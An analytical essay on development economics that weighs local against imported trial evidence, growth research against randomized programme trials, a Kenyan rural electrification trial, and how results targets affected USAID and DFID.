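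### A good estimate from elsewhere or a poor one from home

Officials often have some evidence from their own country, such as a survey comparing pupils in large and small classes. This evidence suffers from selection bias, but Pritchett uses men's heights to show why it may still be a better guide than a trial run elsewhere. Suppose American men average 5 feet 9 inches, with a standard deviation of 3 inches, and every man adds an inch when asked his height. Believing the men gives an error of 1 inch each time. Rejecting their answers as biased and guessing the true average for everyone gives a typical error of 3 inches, and an error of 6 inches for a man who says he is 6 feet 4.

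The general rule compares two errors:

- squared error of a local estimate = bias² + chance error
- squared error of an imported average = variance of the true effects between places + chance error

If the chance errors are similar, the local estimate is better whenever its bias is smaller than the standard deviation of true effects across places.

Pritchett and Sandefur compared local and imported estimates of the effect of class size in India. In one Indian trial, a remedial teacher took the 20 weakest pupils out of class for part of the day, which left the others with their usual teacher and a smaller class. The results implied that ten more pupils in a class would raise the others' marks by 0.064 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. For a flawed local estimate, Pritchett and Sandefur took the classes in the same data that had no remedial teacher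 and compared pupils' progress in larger and smaller ones. For an imported estimate, they used an experiment in Tennessee that randomly assigned young children to small or ordinary classes.

| Evidence used to predict the Indian effect | Effect of ten more pupils | Distance from +0.064 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local comparison, not randomized | +0.027 | 0.037 | 0.0014 |
| Trial in Tennessee | −0.27 | 0.334 | 0.112 |
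| Trial in Kenya | −0.042 to −0.064 | 0.106 to 0.128 | 0.011 to 0.016 |

The first two rows are Pritchett and Sandefur's calculation, and the third applies the same arithmetic to a Kenyan trial that they describe. The error depends heavily on where the imported figure comes from. Kenya's is about a third of Tennessee's, though still about three times the local one. Pritchett and Sandefur call the exercise illustrative, which is fair, because it rests on very few countries and the Indian trial is itself an uncertain measure of the truth. An official who ignored all the evidence and guessed that class size makes no difference would have had a squared error of 0.0041, smaller than either foreign trial's.

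Pritchett's 2021 paper estimates how much private schools raise marks in 32 countries. Private pupils score higher than public pupils by a median of 0.60 standard deviations. Adjusting for family wealth cuts the median gap to 0.32. A further correction, devised by the economist Emily Oster, estimates how much of the remaining gap might reflect advantages that the data don't record, and cuts the median to 0.14. Pritchett treated each country's gap after both corrections as the true effect there, then compared ways of predicting it.

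Using each country's own wealth-adjusted gap gave a typical error of 0.171. Using the average of the 32 true effects for every country gave 0.234, even though that average was exactly right. Relying on a single country could be far worse. Applying the result of a perfect trial in Morocco, where private schools seem to help enormously, to other countries would have produced errors about five times those of the local estimates. The best mixture of the local estimates and the average put a little under 40 per cent of the weight on the average. Subtracting the average bias, 0.14, from each country's own figure did better still, cutting the error to 0.098. A trial can supply an estimate of that bias if researchers also record what a plain comparison would have shown.

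Nobody measured the true effects, which weakens the comparison. Pritchett calculated them from the same surveys as the local estimates, so any errors in those surveys affect both and make the local estimates look more accurate than they are. If hidden advantages explain more than Oster's method assumes, the local estimates are also less accurate than Pritchett reports. The abstract of *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters* (Pritchett and Sandefur, 2015) reports the same advantage for local evidence on microcredit and migration.

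Pritchett's second argument treats a country's observed gap between private and public pupils as the true effect of private schooling plus bias. If private schools raised marks by 0.22 everywhere, the wealth-adjusted gaps of 1.1 in Morocco and 0.15 in Indonesia would imply biases of +0.88 and −0.07. Private pupils would then have large hidden advantages in Morocco and slight hidden disadvantages in Indonesia. Pritchett finds this absurd, though selection does run in opposite directions in some countries. An older study that he and Sandefur discuss found that well-off families in Colombia chose private secondary schools, while public schools in Tanzania picked the strongest pupils by examination and left the others to the private ones. It follows from the different gaps that effects and biases can't both be constant across countries, but we can't tell from them how much each varies.

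An article from the Financial Access Initiative, a research centre at New York University, argues for preferring a trial run elsewhere to a local study that may be biased. Nobody knows in advance how biased the local study is, so nobody can say whether to discount its result by 25 per cent, by 50 per cent or entirely. The article's author would rather learn something credible about one place and then ask how the people there differ from those elsewhere. This is a fair reply to anyone who simply trusts local figures. Pritchett objects that people who make this argument usually don't know how much effects vary between places either, so they are sceptical in only one direction.

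His comparison also requires the programme to exist already where the official works. If no school in the country has tried tutoring, there are no tutored pupils to compare, and a foreign trial may be the best evidence available. This is common for a donor with a new idea, but less so for a ministry deciding whether to expand an existing programme.

### Running the trial again

One writer in Boston Review points out that critics who want to see the same result in a dozen settings before policy changes are asking for more trials. Some researchers have run trials in several countries. Banerjee and colleagues tested "graduation" programmes, which help very poor households start a new livelihood, in six countries, and the gains held across them.

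Deaton concedes that this is surprising, but he doubts that government workers with ordinary incentives would match the results of highly educated foreign assistants who want the project to succeed. He also questions how similar the results were, because the study expressed gains in standard deviations. A programme that raises income by $50 scores 0.5 in a country where the standard deviation is $100, but 0.1 where it is $500. Equal scores may therefore represent unequal gains, and Deaton would prefer something like the rate of return on the money.

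A very similar programme failed in South India. *Our Research*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, summarises a trial there by Jonathan Morduch, Shamika Ravi and Jonathan Bauchet. They found no lasting net effect on consumption, income or assets, because households' earnings from the new livelihood replaced wages they had earned before. The programme had made a large difference elsewhere in South Asia, where wage work was a less attractive alternative. This explanation is more useful to a ministry than an average of the two results, because the ministry can check what local labourers earn.

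Repeating a trial also helps to separate real differences from luck. Two trials of the same programme will give different estimates even if its effect is identical in both places, especially if the trials are small. A meta-analysis pools the trials and uses the uncertainty of each to estimate how much of the variation is due to chance. VoxDev's *Understanding the average effect of microcredit* describes a meta-analysis of seven microcredit trials, whose results many people, including Pritchett and Sandefur, had thought inconsistent. Chance accounted for about 60 per cent of the variance in the estimates, so the standard deviation of the true effects would be a little under two-thirds that of the published estimates.

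That weakens the case against importing results, at least for microcredit, because an imported average misleads only to the extent that true effects vary from place to place. Pritchett and Sandefur allow for this in their 2015 abstract, where they report that the advantage of local evidence shrinks as trials accumulate but may not disappear. Seven is also a small number of trials for estimating how widely effects vary, and pooling doesn't fix flaws in the individual trials. In *Microcredit RCTs in Development*, Bédécarrats, Guérin and Roubaud examined how researchers had carried out six of them and reported many limitations in both internal and external validity.

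### What applies to every method

Deaton insists that most of these problems also affect other kinds of research. His example in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited* is an observational study that he ranks among the best work in economics, in which Raj Chetty and colleagues found that black American children were less likely than white children to rise above their parents' place in the income distribution between 1989 and 2015. Newspapers reported the finding in the present tense, although marriage and imprisonment had been changing in both groups. Economists have long talked about "the" price elasticity of bread, as if it were the same everywhere. The local surveys that Pritchett favours are also out of date by the time anyone acts on them.

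Some of the critique applies particularly to trials. They cost a lot, so there are few of them. They happen only where somebody lets researchers assign the programme at random, and often a charity runs it. As long as funders rank trials above other evidence, officials will find it easier to defend a decision based on a trial from another continent than one based on a careful local survey. This is a form of measurability bias, although it favours a kind of evidence rather than a kind of programme.

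Some results apply beyond the place where the trial was run. Deaton's favourite example is a study by Duflo and Raghabendra Chattopadhyay of Indian village councils. The government had picked some of the councils at random and required them to have a woman as leader. Development agencies had come to believe that giving women power would lead to more spending on children's schooling, food and health, and the Indian results suggested that this was wrong. Because the belief was a general one, evidence from a single country was enough to challenge it. Results may also apply elsewhere when they concern a common mechanism. For example, trials in several settings found that people gave up preventive care when it carried even a small price.

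Copying a whole programme elsewhere is riskier. Progresa, a Mexican scheme, paid poor parents if their children attended school and visited clinics. After it did well in a randomized evaluation, about thirty countries adopted similar schemes. Santiago Levy, who designed Progresa, warned that other countries might lack the schools, the clinics or the political support. Paying parents to take their children to a clinic won't improve health where there is no clinic, and a ministry can check whether clinics exist without running a trial.

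## Did trials draw attention away from economic growth and capable states?

Lant Pritchett thinks development economists spent twenty years on the wrong questions, and he would think so even if every trial's result held everywhere. His *Randomizing Development* (2019) begins with Bill Gates, who had been promoting chickens as a way out of poverty in Africa. Chris Blattman, an economist at the University of Chicago, replied in an open letter that cash might do more good per dollar. He thought a six-country trial comparing the two would be the best investment anyone could make in fighting world poverty. Pritchett asks his readers to imagine proposing this trial to the leaders of Indonesia or Nigeria as a plan for their country.

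### Poverty and the median

Pritchett wants economists to study national development, which he defines as four changes happening together in a country. Its economy becomes more productive, its government responds better to what citizens want, its public bodies get better at their work, and its people treat one another more equally regardless of sex, tribe or religion. These changes happen to whole societies, which researchers can't assign by lottery.

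To show how much is at stake, Pritchett took the World Bank's household surveys and compared each country's poverty rate with its median consumption, which is what the person in the middle consumes. The median alone accounted for as much as 98.8 per cent of the variation in poverty across countries and years. Everything else shares the remaining 1.2 per cent, including measurement error, differences in prices and every anti-poverty programme ever run. He also worked out what various changes would do for a typical country in the poorest quarter:

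| Change | Share of people below $1.90 a day |
|---|---|
| None | 72.2% |
| Unusually low poverty for its median (one standard deviation better) | 68.6% |
| Growth 0.2 percentage points a year faster for 20 years | 67.8% |
| Growth 2 percentage points a year faster for 20 years | 35.9% |

The close fit between the median and the poverty rate is partly arithmetic, because both describe the same distribution. If the median equals the poverty line, half the people are poor whatever the government does. Pritchett replies that a programme could in theory make the poorest people better off without changing the median. In the surveys, however, the poverty rate is rarely far from what the median predicts.

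That fairly summarises how little programmes have done so far, but it doesn't show what an additional dollar would do. For example, a drug that nobody takes explains none of the variation in death rates, but it may still be very effective.

The result for broader measures of well-being is similar. Pritchett built an index of national development from income per person, a democracy score and a rating of government effectiveness. Its correlation with the Social Progress Index, which combines 53 indicators of things such as health, housing and safety, was 0.967. Mozambique's score on the Social Progress Index would rise from about 30 to 36 if the country did unusually well for its level of national development, and to 56 if it improved by one standard deviation on each of the three components. The two measures overlap a little because the Social Progress Index includes political rights.

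### The smell test

For a quick way to judge whether a topic matters to development, Pritchett (2018), in *The Debate about RCTs in Development is Over*, offers four questions, which he calls a smell test:

1. Do rich countries do more of it than poor ones? (Denmark and Malawi)
2. Do rich countries do more of it now than they used to? (Denmark today and in 1870)
3. Do fast-growing countries do more of it than stagnant ones? (Korea and Ghana)
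4. Does a country speed up when it does more of it, and slow down when it does less? (China before and after 1978)

He applied these questions to the 20 kinds of programme that, by Eva Vivalt's count in 2014, had enough rigorous evaluations to compare. They included microfinance, deworming, treated bed nets, school meals, improved stoves and text-message reminders. He concluded that most of what trials had studied fails this test.

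The answers depend on how one words the topic. Bed nets fail the first question because Denmark doesn't hand them out, but "freedom from malaria" passes because Denmark has no malaria. The test also doesn't account for price. Nets may have no noticeable effect on a country's growth rate and still be a very cheap way to keep children alive, which is why GiveWell's donors buy them.

### Putting a price on a small chance

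Large enough programmes could be an exception to Pritchett's pattern. In 2020 Halstead and Hillebrandt, in *Growth and the case against randomistas*, noted that the world spends about $500 million a day on aid and has about 500 million extremely poor people. Giving them that money as cash would add a dollar a day each, enough to take someone living on $1 a day past the $1.90 poverty line. They thought this was a modest goal, because a person on $2 a day is still very poor.

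John Halstead and Hauke Hillebrandt were writing for effective altruists, donors and researchers who try to do as much good as they can with their money and who had given heavily to GiveWell's charities. Halstead and Hillebrandt wanted them to consider funding research on growth and advocacy for policies that promote it, and predicted that about four person-years of searching would find something substantially better than GiveWell's top charities.

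Halstead and Hillebrandt take their main example from Pritchett. The Ford Foundation helped fund a think tank in Delhi, the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), which by many accounts helped prepare the ground for India's economic reforms. Pritchett and colleagues estimated that India's growth accelerations of 1993 and 2002 were worth $3.6 trillion more than business as usual. Pritchett supposed that Ford gave $36 million. Halstead and Hillebrandt modelled the example in a spreadsheet twice, once with assumptions that favour growth and once with assumptions that favour tested programmes.

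| | Favouring growth | Favouring programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the growth episode | $3,572 billion | $455 billion |
| Chance that the grant creates an effective think tank | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that the think tank brings about the episode | 10% | 1% |
| Expected gain | $179 billion | $455 million |
| Return per dollar on growth | about 4,960 | about 13 |
| Return per dollar on the tested programme | 1.7 | 5.4 |

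Growth comes out nearly 3,000 times better in the first version and a little over 2 times better in the second, which Halstead and Hillebrandt treat as roughly a draw. The second version still assumes the grant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off a boom worth hundreds of billions. The two options would come out equal if that chance were about 1 in 2,300, and nobody could distinguish those two probabilities.

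The example was also chosen after its success was known. A fairer test would list every policy institute that foundations have funded since the 1960s, including those in countries that stagnated, and count how many were followed by an economic boom.

The reasoning is easier to inspect with a smaller case. Take an economy of $50 billion that would otherwise not grow at all, and suppose it grows by 1 per cent a year for ten years. The extra output over those years adds up to

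50 × [(1.01 − 1) + (1.01² − 1) + … + (1.01¹⁰ − 1)] ≈ $28 billion

If a $4 million programme of research and advocacy might cause this, it breaks even when its chance of success is

$4 million ÷ $28 billion ≈ 0.00014

or 0.014 per cent, about 1 in 7,000. Discounting future gains at 5 per cent a year raises the figure to about 0.02 per cent. Matching a bed-net charity that returns 5.4 per dollar, without discounting, takes about 0.076 per cent, or 1 in 1,300.

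These probabilities are too small to measure, so a donor can't assume that growth work clears them. Telling a 1 in 7,000 chance from a 1 in 70,000 chance by experience would take tens of thousands of comparable efforts, and the world has about 200 countries. An advocate could claim odds of 1 in 7,000 for almost any policy, and nobody could disprove it. An effort to raise growth might also do harm. If it were as likely to slow growth by a point as to speed it up by a point, the expected gain would be roughly zero, so a donor has to judge the difference between two probabilities that are both too small to observe.

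### Does anyone know how to raise growth?

Pritchett values research by multiplying the chance that it yields usable knowledge, the chance that this knowledge improves what people do, and the size of the resulting gain. He says nearly all economists agree that growth brings far larger gains than any targeted programme. Defenders of trials therefore have to argue that one of the two chances is close to zero for research on growth.

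According to Halstead and Hillebrandt, Banerjee and Duflo argue in *Foreign Affairs* that economists know very little about how to make a country grow faster. Blattman similarly says that the case for growth research rests partly on faith, because it is so hard to connect a growth economist's salary to somebody's better life 40 years later.

Pritchett rejects this, citing China, India, Vietnam and Indonesia, which all changed their policies after looking at the evidence, with the aim of growing faster, and then grew faster. Halstead and Hillebrandt add that if the world's economists cost $300 billion over fifty years, raising the chance of China's policy change in the late 1970s by about 4 percentage points would have been enough to justify the expense.

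Trialists rightly distrust this kind of before-and-after comparison, because a government that is ready to reform may be about to do well anyway. Pritchett's case is stronger for disasters. Economists warned Venezuela's leaders what their policies would lead to, but the leaders carried on, and hyperinflation and a depression followed. He cites research suggesting that growth collapses are more predictable than accelerations, so advice on what to avoid may deserve more trust than advice on how to speed up growth.

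He concedes that some growth advice went badly. Latin America's lost decades and the slump in parts of the former Soviet bloc both followed reforms that economists had recommended. He responds by averaging the results of advice to ten hypothetical countries, all very poor. Nine ignore the advice or find that it doesn't work, while the tenth grows 2 percentage points faster for twenty years. From his table, poverty in the tenth country falls by about 36 percentage points, or 3.6 averaged over all ten. Poverty would fall by the same average amount if all ten became unusually good at reducing poverty for their income. The calculation leaves out any country that the advice made poorer.

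In response to the worry that economists might do harm, Halstead and Hillebrandt argue that a critic can't claim both that economists have no influence on growth and that their influence is dangerous. That's true, but a sceptic can believe that economists do influence growth and have little idea whether they will help or hurt it.

The economics blogger Noah Smith offers another defence of small questions in Noahpinion's *Could development economics be more useful?* Curing ageing would do far more good than a slightly better acne cream, he argues, but nobody tells dermatologists to drop acne, because they can make progress on it. Smith lists ten big theories of why countries get rich, including institutions, geography, culture, free markets and state capacity. Leading economists, many of them Nobel laureates, have worked on nearly all ten, and every theory still has prominent supporters. He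 infers that the questions are hard and that putting more people on them wouldn't settle much.

This is better evidence than the acne comparison, because it bears on what extra effort would achieve. But the theories can be compatible, since weak courts may hold back one country and bad ports another. Dani Rodrik, Ricardo Hausmann and others developed a method called growth diagnostics, which looks for whatever is holding back a particular country at a particular time and doesn't require one theory to be right everywhere. Pritchett notes that this work was maturing just as trials took off.

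### An electricity trial in Kenya

Rural electrification is on Pritchett's list of 20 topics. Electricity passes his smell test more easily than most of the others, since Denmark uses more of it than Malawi does, and more than it did in 1870. Hsu and Van Vuren (2023), in *Can Mass Electrification Still Cause Structural Change*, describe earlier studies that link electricity to higher incomes, more jobs for women and greater industrial output. They write that newer studies, which isolate the effect of electricity more carefully, find that it is negligible.

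The best-known of the newer studies is a trial in western Kenya, which Todd Moss cited as an example of researchers choosing a question to suit their method. *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram 2019) sampled 2,289 unconnected households in 150 communities that already had a transformer, all within 600 metres of it. In half the communities, which formed the comparison group, households could connect at the usual price of $398. The other communities were randomly assigned one of three temporary discounts, and households there had eight weeks to pay.

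| Price of a connection | Households offered it | Share that took it |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 380 | nearly all |
| $171 | 379 | 23.7% |
| $284 | 380 | about 7% |
| $398 | 1,150 | 1.3% |

The Kenyan government had expected much higher demand for electricity connections at $171. Lee and colleagues estimated from households' choices that a connection was worth about $147 to the average household. Supplying one cost $739 even if everyone in the community joined and shared the poles and wires.

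Researchers returned about 16 and 32 months after households were connected to electricity. Newly connected households used around 11 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with 190 in Nairobi. An index of economic outcomes had risen by 0.02 standard deviations, and an index of other outcomes, such as health and test scores, by 0.01. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. People reported being more satisfied with their lives, which may reflect a real gain or politeness to the interviewer.

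Lee and colleagues examined what could have held the results down. Households waited an average of 188 days for power, and about a fifth of the transformers had long blackouts, which lasted four months on average. Many families couldn't raise the money in time. At a hypothetical price of $171, 58 per cent said they would connect, but only 27 per cent said so if they had to pay within six weeks. Construction bills were padded, with 21 per cent fewer poles in the ground than the plans called for. When the researchers simulated easier credit, steady growth in incomes or electricity use, reliable supply, prompt connections and no padded bills, connecting everyone produced a small gain of $83 to $166 per household.

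The choice of research question had a lot to do with the government's plans, not just the trial method. Kenya was about to spend $364 million, mostly from the African Development Bank and the World Bank, on the first stage of a plan to connect four million homes to the electricity grid.

The method did limit what the trial could find. Lee and colleagues compared households that differed only in whether they had a cheap connection, and took the power stations, transmission lines and transformers as given. A national grid's effects on factories and cities would either not reach these villages or reach both groups, so the comparison could not detect them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for research on commercial and industrial customers. They also say the returns on wiring rural homes need to be compared with those on other investments, possibly including electricity for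 industrial sites and towns.

That is close to what Moss recommends, and it can be done without a trial, as Hunt Allcott and two colleagues did when they studied power shortages in Indian industry. In *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?* (2020), Lee, Miguel and Wolfram suggest that programmes may work better if they also supply things that let people do more with power. They also report that households willing to pay more for a connection may gain more from it than those who would join only for free.

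Electricity passes the smell test, yet supplying it this way had almost no measurable effect in the trial in under three years. Rich countries may use more power partly because they are rich, and a test that compares countries can't separate that from any effect of electricity on income.

### Where the attention went

The dispute revived in 2026. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, posted that development economists should explain why South Korea got rich and Bolivia did not, but had instead learned everything about evaluating microfinance and almost nothing about industrialization. Moss wrote that trials had "pretty much overtaken the entire field". In his view, they are useful to a health minister looking for savings, but not to a finance minister or president who wants a high-productivity economy.

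Smith checked the claim against publications. Jessica Leight found in 2022 that about 19 per cent of papers in development economics included a trial. David McKenzie's 2015 count was 13 per cent in the specialist journals and 31 per cent of the development papers in the five most prestigious general journals. Moss's description is therefore an exaggeration, though the higher share in the top journals would matter to young economists seeking tenure.

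Smith concludes that moving every trialist to the big questions would add little to the effort already going into them, much of it from economists outside the development field. His figures don't quite show this, because they don't include the number of non-trial papers that are about growth. They also don't compare the years before trials with the years after, which is necessary to test whether trials displaced other work.

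There is some evidence that trials drew funding away from growth research. Britain's Department for International Development originally paid for the International Growth Centre, which was meant to give poor countries better advice on growth. Pritchett points out that the centre funded a trial of microfinance in Morocco, a subject that nobody claims is a route to national growth. The centre also helped fund the Kenyan electricity trial. Both grants spent money meant for growth research on household trials, but two grants don't establish a trend, and the electricity trial at least concerned infrastructure.

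Pritchett thinks donors began to turn away from national development before trials became common. In *Economic growth, to a non-development economist friend*, he wants 80 per cent of development effort to go to national development and 20 per cent to programmes that soften the effects of its absence. His impression is that donors now do the reverse. He traces the change to the long debt crisis and the end of the Cold War, which removed a strategic reason for helping poor countries to industrialize. In 1990 the World Bank adopted its dollar-a-day poverty line, and in 2000 the Millennium Development Goals set low targets for things that appealed to Western voters, such as finishing primary school. Economists had run only a handful of trials in development by then, and Pritchett recalls helping Duflo, still a graduate student, to get Indonesian data in 1999. He says trials caught on because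 donors had already decided to pay for programmes and wanted proof that they worked.

If that is right, trials are mostly a symptom of the neglect of growth, and a donor who stopped paying for them would probably spend the money on untested programmes. Pritchett guesses that trials have raised the value of programme spending by between nothing and 2 per cent, and he means this as a dismissal. But 2 per cent of four-fifths of the $174 billion that the main donors gave in 2025 would be about $2.8 billion a year, enough to pay for a great many trials.

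Smith concedes that state capacity is one of the few big theories that deserve more work from leading economists. He attributes the neglect partly to the profession's preference for free markets in the late twentieth century, which had nothing to do with trials.

Pritchett's evidence on why states matter comes from health. With Deon Filmer he found that income, inequality, women's schooling, region and whether a country was mainly Muslim accounted for about 95 per cent of the differences in child mortality between countries. Studies of individual treatments suggested that $100 to $1,000 could save a life, while the comparison between countries implied that governments were spending millions for each life saved. Governments may spend more where children are sicker, which would hide some of the benefit. But Pritchett explains the gap by arguing that many public health systems can't turn money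 into treatment, and he cites studies of public clinics in India whose outpatient care did not meet the standard of "do no harm". A vaccine trial won't fix such a clinic, and whether quick local experiments could is a separate question.

One of Moss's readers proposed keeping the small studies but judging them differently. A study now succeeds if it cleanly establishes an effect on an immediate outcome, such as household income. Under the proposal, it would succeed if it helped identify or remove an obstacle to a country's growth, as a study of electricity for businesses might. That would be harder to assess, because a referee can check whether a trial's lottery was fair but has to use judgement to decide whether electricity supply is what holds back Kenya's growth.

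## What did results targets do inside USAID and DFID?

Most aid officials never commission a trial. They run programmes and report on them, and what legislators and auditors want to see in those reports can change the work. Andrew Natsios, a former head of USAID, published the best-known attack on this kind of reporting, *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010). He argued that the demand for numbers was driving the agency out of its most valuable work.

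### The counter-bureaucracy

Natsios took the term "counter-bureaucracy" from William Gormley, a professor at Georgetown University. It refers to the bodies that audit, budget and measure the work of other government agencies. For USAID, these included its own inspector general, the White House budget office and Congress's auditors. Staff also had to follow 1,977 pages of federal purchasing rules. In the late 1980s Nena Vreeland, a USAID officer, asked colleagues back from overseas postings how they had spent their weeks. She recalled that routine requirements had taken up almost all of their time.

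Much of that was ordinary red tape. Natsios uses a separate term, "Obsessive Measurement Disorder", for the belief that counting everything in a government programme will produce better policy and management. He traces it to Robert McNamara, who brought quantitative planning to the Pentagon in the 1960s and then to the World Bank. In 1993 Congress passed the Government Performance and Results Act, which required federal agencies to set goals, measure their progress and report it.

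USAID went further than the law demanded. Its administrator, Brian Atwood, was fighting a proposal to merge the agency into the State Department, and he hoped to use hard numbers to convince its enemies that aid worked. Researchers at George Mason University later ranked USAID first among 24 federal agencies and departments for the quality of its compliance. Critics still complained that it couldn't show results. Atwood came to think that by the second year inspectors were using the targets to shut down programmes that hadn't produced quick results, although some needed five or ten years to work.

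In Afghanistan, the Pentagon and USAID disagreed about how to measure the education programme. The Pentagon wanted to judge it by the number of schools built, while USAID wanted to track children in class, the proportion of girls, textbooks, and trained teachers who turned up for work. The military built schools quickly, but the education ministry often failed to staff them. Natsios admits that USAID's preferred measures didn't show whether the children were learning either.

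### Can managers see the work, or only the result?

Natsios explains the clash with James Q. Wilson's typology of agencies, which is based on whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe the results.

| | Managers can see the outcome | Managers can't see the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers can see the work** | Production agency, such as the Social Security Administration | Procedural agency, such as the workplace safety inspectorate |
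| **Managers can't see the work** | Craft agency, such as the Army Corps of Engineers | Coping agency, such as a police force or the State Department |

Natsios thinks USAID was part craft agency and part coping agency. Vaccination is craft work, because nobody in Washington can watch the teams but deaths and infections can be counted fairly easily. Advising a justice ministry for three years is coping work, because both the work and its result are hard to see. He thinks the reforms of the 1990s tried to turn the whole agency into a production agency, like one that pays pensions. Wilson had warned that managers of production agencies may give most of their attention to whatever is easiest to measure.

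Natsios's central claim is that the programmes "most precisely and easily measured are the least transformational". A donor's contractors can vaccinate children however weak the local government is. Building a ministry that can do the vaccinating itself takes many years and the consent of local leaders, and the donor has to leave before anyone knows whether the ministry will last.

Two of his own examples support the narrower claim that building institutions can produce measurable results, but too slowly for targets due every year or every six months to capture. After 2001 USAID helped to build a network of basic health clinics in Afghanistan, and its staff warned him that measurable results would take at least six or seven years. By 2008 deaths among children under five had fallen by 26 per cent. He also commissioned a study of 20 years of USAID spending on democracy and governance, which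 found that the spending had a significant positive effect on standard indices of democracy, and that some of the effect appeared years later. Donors may favour countries that are about to become more democratic anyway, so this finding is less secure than he makes it sound.

Natsios also has a stake in the argument, since he is an administrator complaining about the people who audited him. A reader of *USAID* (2010), Cate Rogers's Devpolicy summary of the essay, replied that agencies had a poor record of overseeing themselves, and that Natsios wanted different measures for institution-building but didn't say what they were. Some of the pressure for results arose because some countries went through one project after another with no sign that their governments were becoming more capable.

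### Why health's share grew

Health programmes received about 6 per cent of the American foreign aid budget in the 1995 financial year and nearly 30 per cent in 2008. Programmes for the rule of law and good governance received 8 per cent in 2009, or 4 per cent excluding Iraq and Afghanistan. Natsios thinks health's share grew mainly because its results are easier to measure, and because it appeals to politicians and the public.

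His other explanations are strong enough to cast doubt on how much measurability explains. American farm lobbies and environmental groups oppose much agricultural aid, while nobody lobbies against fighting disease. Honest courts threaten powerful people in recipient countries in a way that vaccines mostly don't. Health's share might well have grown for these reasons even if courts had been as easy to measure as clinics.

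Natsios's best anecdote has the same problem. Herbert Beckington, USAID's inspector general from 1977 to 1994, attacked the agency's long-term development projects for missed deadlines and incomplete paperwork. He left Natsios's own disaster relief bureau alone, though it worked in war zones where money was hard to trace. Natsios puts this down to relief being popular, fast and visible, with measurable results, but any one of those might have been enough to explain it.

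A falling share doesn't have to mean less money, either. Natsios says USAID's spending more than doubled after 2001. If the whole aid budget merely doubled between 1995 and 2008, from 100 to 200, health would have gone from 6 to 60, and everything else from

100 − 6 = 94 to 200 − 60 = 140

Other programmes would then have grown by about half while their share shrank. Natsios gives no earlier figure for governance, so we can't tell from his numbers whether its funding fell. Iraq and Afghanistan suggest that the United States would pay for governance work, however hard to measure, when it had a strong enough political reason.

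His evidence on scholarships is better. USAID officers told him repeatedly that training foreign officials and civic leaders was the most successful thing the agency did. He reports 17,000 to 18,000 scholarships in the 1980s, without making clear whether that was the number each year, and fewer than 1,000 a year by 2010. Even if the larger figure covers the whole decade, the yearly number fell by more than 40 per cent. He blames demands for controls and for faster results than scholarships could deliver. That is an insider's judgement, but scholarships don't have natural opponents, as farm aid does, who might explain the fall instead.

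### PEPFAR

The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which George W. Bush launched in 2003, accounts for a large part of health's rise. Natsios singled it out for criticism. According to Devpolicy, he objected that it used a similar design in every country and reported numbers such as people treated and treatments dispensed. Patients who start antiretroviral drugs must take them for life, so he asked who would supply the drugs when the American money ended. He wanted building health institutions to take priority over treatment.

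The number of people on HIV treatment is a good measure, though. The drugs work and untreated HIV is nearly always fatal, so the number of patients taking them comes close to the number of people kept alive. PEPFAR came to pay for the treatment of millions. Reforming health ministries might have served their children better, but it would have come too late for many of the patients. PEPFAR is therefore a poor example of measurability bias unless the same money would have saved more lives through ministries, and Natsios doesn't estimate whether it would have.

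His worry about what happens afterwards was reasonable. The United States has since cut PEPFAR, and a patient who loses the drugs loses most of the years of life they would have added. That is a good reason to spend part of an HIV budget on local supply and staff, but a much weaker reason to have treated fewer people.

Counting deliveries works less well when people still have to use what they receive. Another reader of Rogers's article pointed out that the American malaria programme counted nets shipped and handed out. Household surveys often already measured anaemia and malaria parasites, but the programme didn't use those results to judge its own effectiveness.

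### DFID's results agenda

In Britain, DFID used targets to divide its budget. In 2011 it asked its country offices to compete for money by forecasting the results they could achieve. The official watchdog for British aid, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), reviewed this in *DFID's approach to delivering impact* (June 2015). It found that the offices overbid because they had little time to study the evidence and DFID encouraged them to be ambitious. The Pakistan and Nepal offices cut their targets by 18 and 23 per cent in the year they bid.

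DFID also began to publish a results framework that added up achievements across countries. Of its 22 indicators of development results, 15 had targets for 2015. The last column below is calculated by division. DFID had about a year left to meet the targets when it reported these figures.

| Indicator | Target for 2015 | Reported by 2013–14 | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| People "supported to have choice and control over their own development" | 40 million | 85.8 million | 215% |
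| Births with a nurse, midwife or doctor | 2 million | 3.6 million | 180% |
| People reached with water, sanitation or hygiene work | 60 million | 43 million | 72% |
| Newborn lives saved | 250,000 | 64,000 | 26% |
| People with better rights to land and property | 6 million | 1.5 million | 25% |

DFID did best on its vaguest indicator. It also far exceeded its target for attended births but fell well short of its target for saving newborn lives, even though attended births are supposed to save them. Some targets may have been harder to meet than others. Still, officials looking for good news would have found it more easily in services delivered than in deaths prevented.

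Some of DFID's counting methods were odd. When it funded part of a government's education budget, it claimed the same share of the pupils. If it contributed £20 million to a province with 10 million pupils and a budget of £1 billion, it could claim 2 per cent of the pupils, or 200,000. If the province then raised its budget to £1.25 billion, DFID's claim would fall to 1.6 per cent, or 160,000. DFID's claim fell in this way in the Pakistani province of Punjab, where it was trying to increase education spending. In nutrition, a child counted as "reached" after a single deworming tablet, whether or not the child's nutrition improved.

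Ministers also wanted value for money, which DFID defined as getting the most impact from each pound. Assessments were supposed to cover the price of inputs, the output they produced, whether the intended results followed, and the impact relative to cost. ICAI found that they rarely got past the price of inputs, and sometimes outputs. An economist often did the calculations when a programme's design was nearly finished, and staff didn't trust the figures enough to use them to choose between programmes. In the programmes ICAI reviewed, nobody had compared the forecast with the actual impact. Since staff didn't use the figures to choose programmes, the figures can't have distorted those choices very much. But contractors felt pressure to cut costs and reach more people, and some said this made results worse.

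Results targets also brought gains. After floods in Pakistan in 2010, DFID tracked what each partner paid for supplies and delivered with them, and for the next year's floods it cut its partners from 42 to 3, keeping the efficient ones. A target for women's access to security and justice helped make their interests, which officials had neglected, central to work in that field. Because a trade programme in southern Africa had specific targets, ICAI could check its claim to have met 83 per cent of them, and found that it had fully met only 21 per cent.

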